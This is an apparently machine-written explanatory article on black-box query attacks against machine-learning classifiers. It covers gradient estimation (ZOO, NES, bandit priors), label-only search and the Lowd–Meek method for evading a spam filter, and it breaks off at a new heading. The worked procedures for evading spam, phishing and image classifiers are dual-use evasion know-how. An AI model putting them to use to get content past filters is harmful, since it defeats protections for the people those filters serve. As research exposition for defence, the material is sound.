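# Black-box query attacks on machine-learning models

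## What a query attack is and what the attacker sees

In a black-box query attack, the attacker makes a machine-learning model err by sending it inputs and using only the answers it returns. A query is one such input together with its answer. The attacker starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a cat, and submits a slightly altered copy. The attacker uses each answer to choose the next alteration, and continues until the model labels the picture as something other than a cat, although a person would still see one. The attacker never sees the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) or its gradients (the rates at which its output changes as each part of the input changes).

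Any customer of an online image-labelling service has this access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces that operators provide for normal use.

### Evasion, poisoning and degrees of access

Attacks differ first in when the attacker intervenes. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model errs on it. The altered input is an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the model trained on it errs later. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy in general, poisoning that causes errors on a few chosen inputs, and the backdoor, a pattern that makes the model give the wrong answer whenever an input contains it. Query attacks are usually evasion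 attacks.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient and work out which way to change each pixel. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries. NIST describes a range of "gray-box" cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box attacks serve mostly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has to use queries to get the information a white-box attacker can calculate, and most of the research on query attacks concerns how to use fewer of them.

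Queries can cost money. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) cites Google's charge at the time of $1.50 for 1,000 image queries. At that rate, 10,000 queries on one picture, a common limit in experiments, cost $15. In *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) tested their method on 1,000 images against their own models, but on only 50 against Google's service because of the same charge. It succeeded on 84% of those 50. Rate limits and the fear of arousing suspicion also restrict attackers. The number of queries an attacker may make on one input is called the query budget. This budget hardly matters in some settings. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, mentions a model that runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, where the parameters stay hidden but queries cost almost nothing.

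An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a class the attacker chose beforehand, such as "fire engine" for a picture of a cat. Targeted attacks are harder, so *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* allows them up to 30,000 iterations in its experiments, compared with 10,000 for untargeted attacks.

### How large a change may be

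If there were no limit on the change, the attacker could just replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. Researchers therefore limit the size of the perturbation, the change added to the original input, and write this limit as ε. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all.

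Researchers usually measure the perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) sets ε to 0.05 for ℓ∞ and 5 for ℓ2 in its tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every number in the picture, but none by more than 0.05, or about 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change 25 numbers from 0 to 1 if the rest stay the same, because the square root of 25 is 5. Changing all 150,528 numbers by 0.05 would give an ℓ2 norm of about 19.4, nearly four times the limit. Because the two limits allow such different changes, a result under one norm is little guide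 to results under the other.

Both norms approximate what a person would notice, but real attackers need not respect either. In a study described by NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples on which a commercial phishing-page detector was uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without running any optimisation. Cropping an image can change nearly every pixel value while leaving the content clear to a person. The small-ε setting is more a convenient test bed than a description of how fraudsters work.

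### What each kind of answer reveals

A classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest. Write f_k(x) for the score of class k on input x, and y for the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over k≠y of f_k(x)

The model classifies the input correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. When the margin is zero, the input lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. In a targeted attack with chosen class t, the attacker tries to lower a different quantity, the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t.

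Suppose the model gives the cat photograph a score of 0.62 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", the label with the next-highest score. The margin is 0.32. The attacker changes a patch of pixels, and the scores become 0.58 and 0.33, which reduces the margin to 0.25. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees these scores and knows how much the change helped. In a label-only attack (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"), the attacker sees only the label "cat" before and after the change, and so can't tell that it helped.

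Many commercial services fall between these cases because they return scores for only the few most likely classes. If the service reports only the top class and its score, the attacker in the example sees the score fall from 0.62 to 0.58 but cannot tell whether "dog" gained the lost 0.04 or it was spread over a thousand other classes, and so cannot compute the margin. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for such partial scores. They built a second by adapting a strong score-based method and compared it with a label-only attack, with a limit of 100,000 queries. The label-only attack usually did better even though it ignored the score, which suggests that extra information helps only an attacker who has an algorithm suited to it.

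### Two problems and one loop

The two kinds of feedback lead to two different mathematical problems. With scores, the attacker usually fixes ε and lowers the margin:

minimise m(x̂), subject to ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input and x̂ is the altered one. The altered input must also be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The attack can stop as soon as the margin falls below zero.

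With labels alone there is no margin to lower, so the attacker turns the problem round and starts from an input on which the model already errs. What remains is to make the perturbation small:

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖, subject to the model's label for x̂ differing from y

The attacker can start from a photograph of another object or from the cat picture with heavy noise added. In a targeted attack, the starting point must be an input that the model already assigns to the chosen class. The attacker starts from such an input because the model returns only a label. Close to the original photograph, almost every query returns "cat", and the attacker learns nothing from the repeated label. The label changes from one query to the next near the decision boundary, so the attacker learns which side of the boundary each input is on.

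By convention, score-based attacks work within a fixed ε and label-only attacks shrink the perturbation, but there are exceptions. Suya and colleagues list label-only attacks that work within a fixed ε. Some score-based attacks search for the smallest perturbation, which takes significantly more queries, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues.

Whatever the problem, the procedure has the same skeleton. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of such attacks, break it into four blocks, and in slightly simplified form it runs as follows:

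1. Start from the original input (score-based) or from an input on which the model already errs (label-only).
2. Query the model with the current input and record the answer.
3. Propose a change, and query again to test it.
4. Keep the change if it helps and discard it if not; then go back to step 3 until the attack succeeds or the query budget runs out.

A change helps in the first problem if it lowers the margin, and in the second if it makes the perturbation smaller while the label stays wrong. In the cat example, the score-based attacker keeps the change that lowered the margin from 0.32 to 0.25. If the next proposal raises the margin to 0.27, the attacker discards it and returns to the picture at 0.25, having used another query.

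Attacks differ mainly in step 3. Some try a random change and use a single query to test it. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) criticizes these methods for rejecting many of the changes they try and making no use of the rejected ones. Other attacks first estimate the gradient by querying several points around the current input, then step in the estimated direction. This produces better changes but takes more queries. Ma and colleagues give 50 queries as an example for one estimate.

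### Surrogate models and transfer attacks

An attacker can also avoid the loop with a transfer attack, which uses a surrogate model that the attacker owns as a stand-in for the target. Because the attacker has access to the surrogate's parameters, they can compute the perturbation on it with an ordinary gradient-based white-box attack. They then use the altered input unchanged on the target. Li and colleagues explain that this can work because models trained on the same data may have similar decision boundaries, so an input that crosses the surrogate's boundary may also cross the target's.

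Transfer is the only option for an attacker who cannot query at all, such as someone sending malware to a victim whose detection system they cannot test. Ma and colleagues report that success is typically low in targeted attacks and when the surrogate's structure differs greatly from the target's, because the surrogate's gradient then points too far from the true one. An attacker relying only on transfer gets no response from the target that would reveal this error. In poisoning, the attacker can likewise craft the corrupt training data against a surrogate, and Cinà and colleagues observed that most black-box poisoning had taken this form.

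### Measuring success

Papers on query attacks usually report the success rate, which is the share of inputs on which the attack works, and the mean and median number of queries. *Back in Black* (2021) sorts published success rates by the conditions an attack had to meet to count as a success: a wrong answer from the model, a query budget, and a limit ε on the perturbation. A rate based only on wrong answers is not comparable with one based on attacks that also had to stay within a query budget and ε. For example, label-only attacks start from an input that the model already gets wrong, so without a limit on the perturbation's size they would all have a 100% success rate at the first query.

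Query counts can mislead because researchers commonly compute them over successful attacks only, which makes an attack that fails on difficult inputs look fast. Suppose two attacks are run on the same 100 images. The first breaks 30 of them in 100 queries each and fails on the rest. The second breaks the same 30 in 100 queries each, and another 65 in 2,000 queries each. The median over successes is 100 queries for the first attack and 2,000 for the second, although the second does at least as well on every image.

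Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their Square Attack with SimBA-DCT, an earlier score-based method, on the Inception v3 image classifier. They limited each perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 5 and each attack to 10,000 queries.

| | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Mean queries, own successes | 651 | 1,100 |
| Median queries, own successes | 564 | 385 |
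| Mean queries, shared successes | 647 | 352 |
| Median queries, shared successes | 552 | 181 |

Square Attack has a higher mean query count than SimBA-DCT when each attack is averaged over its own successes, because Square Attack's successes include many hard images on which SimBA-DCT failed. The last two rows cover only the images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded. On those images, Square Attack's mean falls to about a third of its earlier value and its median to less than half, while SimBA-DCT's figures barely change.

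Counting queries only on the images where both attacks succeed leaves out the hard images, where the stronger attack has its advantage. Li and colleagues warn that the mean over successes "gives a false sense for low success rate attack methods", and they add a mean over all images and a curve of the success rate against the number of queries. If each failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries, the means for the two attacks in the table are roughly 3,970 for SimBA-DCT and 1,730 for Square Attack, which reverses their order when only successes are counted. Under the same rule, the median jumps to 10,000 once an attack fails on more than half of the images.

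## A spam filter probed with yes-or-no questions

A spam filter either blocks a message or delivers it, so the sender learns one bit of information per message. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked what an attacker can achieve with that information. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can test whether the filter blocks any other. A spammer could do this by opening an account with an email provider and sending test messages to it.

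The attacker wants the cheapest message that the filter accepts. Cost measures how far a message departs from the sales pitch the spammer would most like to send:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

Here xᴬ is the ideal message, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would have a higher cost than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, the sum of the absolute changes.

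### Finding the cheapest change

A linear filter multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker knows the features but not the weights or the threshold. Suppose the weights are 2, 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 3, and all three features are equally hard to change. The ideal message, (2, 1, 2), scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the filter blocks it. The accepted message is (0, 0, 0).

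The attacker first looks for a feature that flips the class by replacing the blocked message's values, one at a time, with those of the accepted message. Here the first replacement flips it, giving (0, 1, 2), which scores 2 and which the filter accepts. The first feature's weight must therefore be positive, because the larger value led to the block. With n features, this step takes at most n queries.

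The boundary now lies somewhere between 0 and 2 on the first feature. The attacker finds it by binary search, testing the midpoint, keeping the half in which the class changes, and repeating. At 1 the score is 4 and the filter blocks the message. At 0.5 the score is exactly 3, which does not exceed the threshold, so the filter accepts it. At 0.75 the filter blocks it. Eight queries shrink the interval from 2 to 2/2⁸, or about 0.008, so the attacker can place the boundary at 0.5 to within 0.01. Ten more queries would make the interval about a thousand times smaller.

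The attacker can't learn the absolute size of the weights from yes-or-no answers, because doubling all the weights and the threshold would leave every answer the same. Instead, they treat the first weight as 1 and measure the others against it. They lower the first feature by another 1, from 0.5 to −0.5 (the model allows any value), and then raise the second feature until the filter blocks the message again. They find this point with a line search, taking larger and larger steps until the class changes and then halving the interval as before. The second feature has to rise by 2 to offset the drop of 1 in the first, so its weight is half the first weight. The third has to rise by 4, so its weight is a quarter of the first.

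Finally, the attacker returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Spreading the change over several features can't reduce the total cost, because no other feature lowers the score by more per unit of cost. With equal costs, the best choice is the first feature, and the attacker finds with one last line search that lowering it by 1.5 brings the score down to 3. The second feature alone would have to fall by 3, and the third by 6. If the first feature cost five times as much to change as the others, lowering it by 1.5 would cost 7.5, so the attacker would do better to lower the second by 3, which would cost 3.

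### What the proofs cover

Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear filters with continuous features, this procedure comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost using polynomially many queries. The number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the digits needed to write down the filter and the starting messages, whereas in an exhaustive search it could double with each added feature.

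Many spam filters instead use Boolean features, which record only whether a word is present or absent. Binary search doesn't work on these features because they have no values between 0 and 1. Even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's answer is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Lowd and Meek proved this using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a given total. Suppose a filter flags messages that score above 12, and its words have weights 3, 5, 9 and 0.5. The fourth word matters only if the others present add up to exactly 12, as 3 and 9 do. If the threshold were 13, the fourth word would never matter, because no combination of the others adds up to 13. Checking for such a combination is easy with three words but can be extremely hard with thousands.

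The attacker can still find a message close to the ideal one without settling that question. They start from the accepted message and list the words in which it differs from the ideal one. They undo each difference they can while the filter still accepts the message, then try to replace any two differences with a single new one, and stop when neither move works. If every changed word counts equally, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If an accepted message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would lower the score by more than some two of the current changes together. The attacker could then have swapped those two for that one, and the search would not have stopped.

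### The cost in messages

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker could change only words from one of three lists: a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common words, or 1,000 random ones. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

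| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
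| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The messages were much closer to optimal than the proof requires, and even the worst had an adversarial cost only 1.5 times the minimum. However, the attack could require many queries. At one message per second, 261,000 queries would take three days, and 9,000 would take two and a half hours. The figures also exclude runs where the attacker never found a first word that flipped the class, which were 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could usually recover by starting from a different pair of messages. They had designed the method to be easy to analyse and thought domain knowledge could greatly reduce the number of queries. They left open whether the method would work against a filter that is retrained often, which matters for an attack lasting days.

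### Classifiers with one convex side

The method for continuous features measures the weight of every feature, but the attacker needs only one message that the filter accepts and that differs little from the original spam. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that the attacker can find such a message without measuring the weights, and that the classifier need not be linear. Their method works if either the blocked inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Both sets are convex for a linear filter, while only the accepted set is convex for an anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere.

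If the blocked side is convex, the attacker can pick a cost C and test the messages that raise or lower a single feature at a cost of exactly C. With D features, these 2D messages are the corners of the set of all messages that cost at most C. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity implies that it blocks the whole set, so the minimum cost is above C. If it accepts a corner, the minimum is at most C. In the example, the filter blocks all six corners at a cost of 1 but accepts (0, 1, 2) at a cost of 2. The attacker then narrows the range by binary search and approaches the minimum of 1.5 without learning the other two weights.

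With 1,000 features and 16 halvings, this takes at most 32,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues reduced the maximum to about 18,000 by halving several times along one feature before checking the others. They also proved that no method can guarantee success in this setting with fewer than 1,000 queries.

When only the accepted side is convex, the accepted message closest to the attacker's original need not lie at a corner. The attacker instead samples the accepted region with a random walk and repeatedly cuts away the part that cannot contain a closer message. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. This is polynomial, but for 1,000 features it comes to around 10¹⁵ queries, ignoring constant factors.

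These results hold for ℓ1 costs. A longer version of the work, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), also covers the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms common in image attacks. If the blocked side is convex, the 2D corners (two for each of D features) no longer enclose all the points within a given cost under these norms. The largest sphere that fits between corners at distance 1 has a radius of only 1/√D, or 0.01 for 10,000 features. Testing more directions does not solve the problem. Under ℓ2, any method guaranteed to come within twice the minimum cost needs at least (4/3)^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, which is about 1.3 million for 100 features and more than 10⁶² for 1,000. Under ℓ∞, any guarantee better than twice the minimum also takes exponentially many queries. If the accepted side is convex instead, the random-walk method still works under both norms.

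None of this guarantees success against a neural network, which can divide its inputs so that neither side is convex. The network may block every corner and still accept an input between them. A feature's weight measured at one point also doesn't show its effect elsewhere. Binary search still finds a crossing on any line from a blocked input to an accepted one, and two later label-only attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, also start across the boundary from the original and move back towards it. But a much closer crossing may exist in a direction the attacker never tried. Lowd and Meek give an extreme case, a classifier that accepts only two inputs. An attacker who has the one farther from the original can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

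### Whether real attackers probe

Spammers did look for feedback, at the time through web bugs, which are images or sounds that the mail program fetches from the sender's server when someone opens the message. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, described a web bug that used a silent background sound and advised filter vendors to block web bugs so that spammers would learn nothing. Malayter (2003), in the mailing-list discussion *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*, explained that the web bug in a real spam message, which also contained random words, would let the sender know that the address was valid and that someone had viewed the message. Senders can use that information to maintain an address list even if they never adjust the wording.

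A web bug is also a poor source of labels because it shows only that something accessed the message, which the filter may still have marked as spam, as Wittel and Wu pointed out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. An account on the target system would give clearer answers. Spammers could also test messages on their own computers, since they had acquired the filtering tools, according to Boing Boing's *Spam ecosystem breeding hardier UCE* (2003).

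In the best-documented systematic probe from this period, the researcher Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words added, and trained a second filter on the copies that got through to find the most effective words, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). Wittel and Wu thought this too much effort against a single user but possibly worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. They described spammers' actual methods as generally simple, such as splitting words or disguising letters. Their own attack added 100 common English words to a short spam message, without using any feedback from the filter. The SpamBayes filter classified 943 of 1,000 such copies as legitimate, while another filter, CRM114, caught every copy.

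Later evidence from other fields also points to simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied the phishing pages with cropped or blurred images mentioned earlier. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify any attacker who computed gradients to craft a real attack. This does not rule out query attacks, since Lowd and Meek's spammer computes no gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers might try random changes and keep the best, which would be a query attack, but presents this as an assumption rather than an observation.

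Some targets are also easier to query than others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't easily query network intrusion detectors, and that the most practical attack on them is to make changes blindly, without queries. An email provider's spam filter is more exposed to queries because anyone can open an account and send messages to it.

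## ZOO and NES: estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees a neural network's scores can use queries to estimate its gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each pixel changes. These rates depend on the current image, unlike the fixed pixel weights of a linear filter, which an attacker could measure once.

Write F(x) for the number the attacker wants to lower, such as the margin, and g₁, g₂ and so on for its slopes. A small perturbation δ changes F by roughly the sum of each slope times the change in that number:

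F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

If no number may change by more than ε, the attacker lowers F the most by moving every number by ε against its slope. F then falls by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. A white-box attacker can do this in a single step, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Suppose the cat photograph, with its margin of 0.32, consists of 268,203 numbers whose slopes have an average size of 0.00003. Changing one number by 0.05 moves the margin by 0.0000015 on average. Changing all of them by 0.05 in the right directions lowers the margin by about 0.40, which is enough to make the model err. If the attacker picks the directions at random, the rises and falls nearly cancel, and the margin typically moves by less than 0.001.

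### From two scores to a full gradient

The attacker can measure one slope by raising a single number by a small amount h, lowering it by h, and comparing the results:

slope ≈ [F(x + he) − F(x − he)] / 2h

Here e is a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of the chosen number. If F is 0.3200002 at the first point and 0.3199998 at the second, and h is 0.0001, the estimated slope is 0.0000004 / 0.0002 = 0.002. The curvature of F adds the same amount to both values, so it cancels, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of h.

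This finite-difference method needs precise scores, because rounding them to two decimals would hide the difference. It also needs a model that accepts unrounded inputs, because the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 40 times this h.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used the method to attack neural networks. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. ZOO started from a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner and replaced the true gradient with estimates. It is a score-based attack with no fixed ε. It minimises the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation plus a multiple of a margin-like term, which compares the logarithms of the scores rather than the scores themselves. A confident model puts nearly all of its score on one class. Raising a rival class from 0.0006%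 to 0.006% hardly changes the ordinary margin, but it changes the logarithm as much as any other tenfold rise in the score would.

Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. At two queries per number, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, which would have cost about $805 at Google's price for image queries. A targeted attack can need hundreds of gradient steps. Measuring each slope from one side only, by comparing F(x + he) with F(x), would reduce the queries per gradient to 268,204 but give less accurate slopes.

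### How ZOO reduces the cost

In each round, Chen and colleagues' attack picks 128 numbers at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes and updates only those numbers, which avoids computing the full gradient. It sets the size of each update with Adam, a standard optimiser that takes account of earlier slopes for the same number.

For large images, ZOO also reduces the search space. It optimises a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to 299 by 299 before adding it to the full-resolution photograph, which leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust instead of 268,203. Some images have no adversarial example this coarse, so in difficult cases the attack moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels once progress slows. In these larger spaces it uses importance sampling, choosing pixels more often in regions where it has already made large changes. Those regions tend to contain the main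 object, while corners and edges usually matter less.

Chen and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on 150 ImageNet photographs, using only the coarsest search space and a limit of 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per image. It succeeded on 88.9% of them, with an average perturbation ℓ2 norm of 1.20. The white-box attack succeeded on all of them, with an average of 0.37. ZOO therefore came fairly close to white-box performance, but attacking 1,000 images could cost more than half a million dollars at Google's price per query.

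The ZOO paper tests a targeted attack on a single picture, a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. Inception v3 gave "bagel" a score of 97.0% and the target class, "grand piano", 0.0006%. With all the techniques in use, the attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling, it took until round 17,403. When the search space was not enlarged gradually, the attack had not succeeded by round 20,000. A single image can't show how much each technique helps in general, but the last result suggests that the method works badly in a large search space.

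### Random directions instead of single pixels

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) changed all the numbers in the image at once. They adapted natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising functions without derivatives. For an image of d numbers, the attacker draws a random direction u, a list of d independent samples from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker then queries the model at x + σu, where σ is a small step size.

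NES works with a blurred version of F, its average over all the points x + σu. Moving x shifts the probabilities of these points but leaves F at each point unchanged. To differentiate the average, the attacker therefore needs only the derivative of the normal distribution, which is known. The result is

gradient of the blurred F = (1/σ) × average of F(x + σu) u

Since −u is as likely as u, the attacker can query both sides and combine the answers. This removes the part of F that is the same on both sides and would only add noise. With n directions, the estimate is

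g = (1/2nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

When σ is small, the difference in brackets is about 2σ times the slope of F along uᵢ. Each term is therefore a direction multiplied by the slope along it. If F falls along uᵢ, the slope is negative and the term points opposite to uᵢ.

Suppose an image has only two numbers and the true gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The slope along the direction (1, 1) is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which contributes (0.2, 0.2). The slope along (1, −1) is 0.6, which contributes (0.6, −0.6). The average of the two contributions is (0.4, −0.2), the true gradient. Random directions seldom give the exact gradient, but the estimate is right on average. Each entry of a contribution is that entry's own slope times the square of a random number, plus every other entry's slope times a product of two independent random numbers. The squares average 1 and the products average zero, so only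 the entry's own slope remains.

### How rough the estimate is

The mixed-in slopes cancel only on average, and larger images have more of them. For small σ, the expected squared length of the error is (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient. With d = 268,203 numbers and n = 50 directions, the error is about 73 times as long as the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/d), or 0.014, so the angle is about 89.2 degrees.

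Such an estimate is still useful. To the extent that F is linear over the distance σ, the angle between the estimate and the gradient cannot exceed 90 degrees, because the attacker has measured the slope along every direction used. A small enough step against the estimate therefore lowers F. Halving the error takes four times as many directions. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient itself takes about d directions. At two queries per direction, this takes as many queries as measuring every slope by finite differences, so NES saves queries only if the attacker can make do with a poor estimate.

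Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how inaccurate a gradient estimate can be and still fool a model. They gave FGSM the correct sign for a random 20% of the slopes and random signs for the rest, so about 60% were correct. A single step with ε at 0.05 then fooled Inception v3 on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. A 50-direction NES estimate is much less accurate, and would have only about 50.5% of the signs right if all the slopes were equally large, so the attacker has to take many steps.

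In each step, the attacker moves every number by a fixed amount η against the sign of its estimated slope, then projects the result back into the permitted range:

new x = clip(x − η sign(g)), within ε of the original

If a pixel value starts at 0.40 and ε is 0.05, it must stay between 0.35 and 0.45. A step of 0.01 from 0.445 would take it to 0.455, so the attacker sets it to 0.45. With 50 directions and two queries for each, a step requires 100 queries. This count follows the published pseudocode; the accompanying text describes 50 points in mirrored pairs, which would require 50 queries.

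Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001. A larger σ makes the difference between the two scores easier to detect but averages F over a wider region. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), raising σ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

### Full scores, the top score or only a label

Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and a randomly chosen target class for each image. The last column of the table shows what the median number of queries would cost at Google's price.

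| What the attacker sees | Images | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 |
| Top class and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 |
| Top class only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 |

When the model returns all class scores, 11,550 queries allow about 115 steps. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that their attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. They did not compare the attacks directly, because ZOO minimises an ℓ2 norm and theirs works within an ℓ∞ limit.

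If the service returns only the top class and its score, an attacker who starts from the cat can't see the score for "fire engine". The second variant therefore starts from a photograph of a fire engine and moves it towards the cat. The attacker first allows each number to differ from the cat picture by up to 0.5, then lowers this limit by 0.001 at a time. Between reductions, NES steps raise the score for "fire engine" so that it stays the top class. If no step keeps it there, the attacker raises the limit slightly and tries a smaller reduction. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 450 reductions. At 100 queries per gradient estimate, that comes to 45,000 queries, close to the median in the table.

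An attacker who sees only the label has to construct a score. They make 50 copies of the current image, add random noise of up to 0.001 to each number, and use the share of copies that the model still assigns to the target class as the score. An image for which 40 copies keep the label is probably farther inside the target class than one for which only 10 do. Each value of F now takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold rise in the median number of queries.

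### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. For each image, the service returned a varying number of labels, up to ten, each with a confidence score. These scores were not probabilities and did not add up to one. Google did not publish a list of the several thousand possible labels.

They used the top-score variant on a photograph of skiers, which the service had given labels such as "skiing", with "dog" as the target. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that still looked like the skiers, but the service's top label for it was "dog", at 91%. Labels such as "snow" (84%) and "winter" (67%) remained lower on the list. The limit ε was 0.1, twice the value in the ImageNet tests.

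They demonstrated the attack on this one image and reported neither a query count nor a success rate. The result shows that a targeted attack on such a service was possible, but not that it was reliable or needed few queries.

### Reusing earlier and neighbouring gradients

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, a standard way of estimating an unknown list of numbers from too few measurements to determine them. Least squares is optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. An attacker needs prior knowledge to do much better, and the three researchers identified two kinds.

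Gradients change little from one step to the next. Along the path of an NES attack, the cosine between successive gradients was typically about 0.9, yet NES estimates each one from scratch. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so the attacker can divide the image into square tiles and estimate one slope for each tile and colour. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, for example, reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of about 36.

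Their method borrows from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the reward for the option they just tried. The attacker keeps a guess at the gradient, which carries over from one round to the next. In each round, they draw a random direction and make two versions of the guess, one with a little of that direction added and one with a little subtracted. They move the image slightly along each version, query the model on both results and shift the guess towards the version that did better. They then move the image a small step along the updated guess. Each round takes two queries rather than 100.

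They compared the methods in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with 10,000 images and a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The query counts below cover only the images on which NES succeeded.

| Method | Failures, ℓ∞ | Mean queries, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ2 | Mean queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, reusing past gradients | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
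| Bandit, with tiles as well | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Under ℓ∞, reusing past gradients halved the failure rate, and adding tiles more than halved it again. Under ℓ2, most of the improvement came from the tiles. With both changes, the bandit attack needed 2.5 times fewer queries than NES under ℓ∞ and 2.9 times fewer under ℓ2. The text of *Prior Convictions* gives a factor of five for ℓ2, which these figures don't support.

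A surrogate model can supply a third kind of prior knowledge, because its gradient is a guess at the target model's gradient. Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks that also used a surrogate used queries most efficiently.

### Searching for the signs alone

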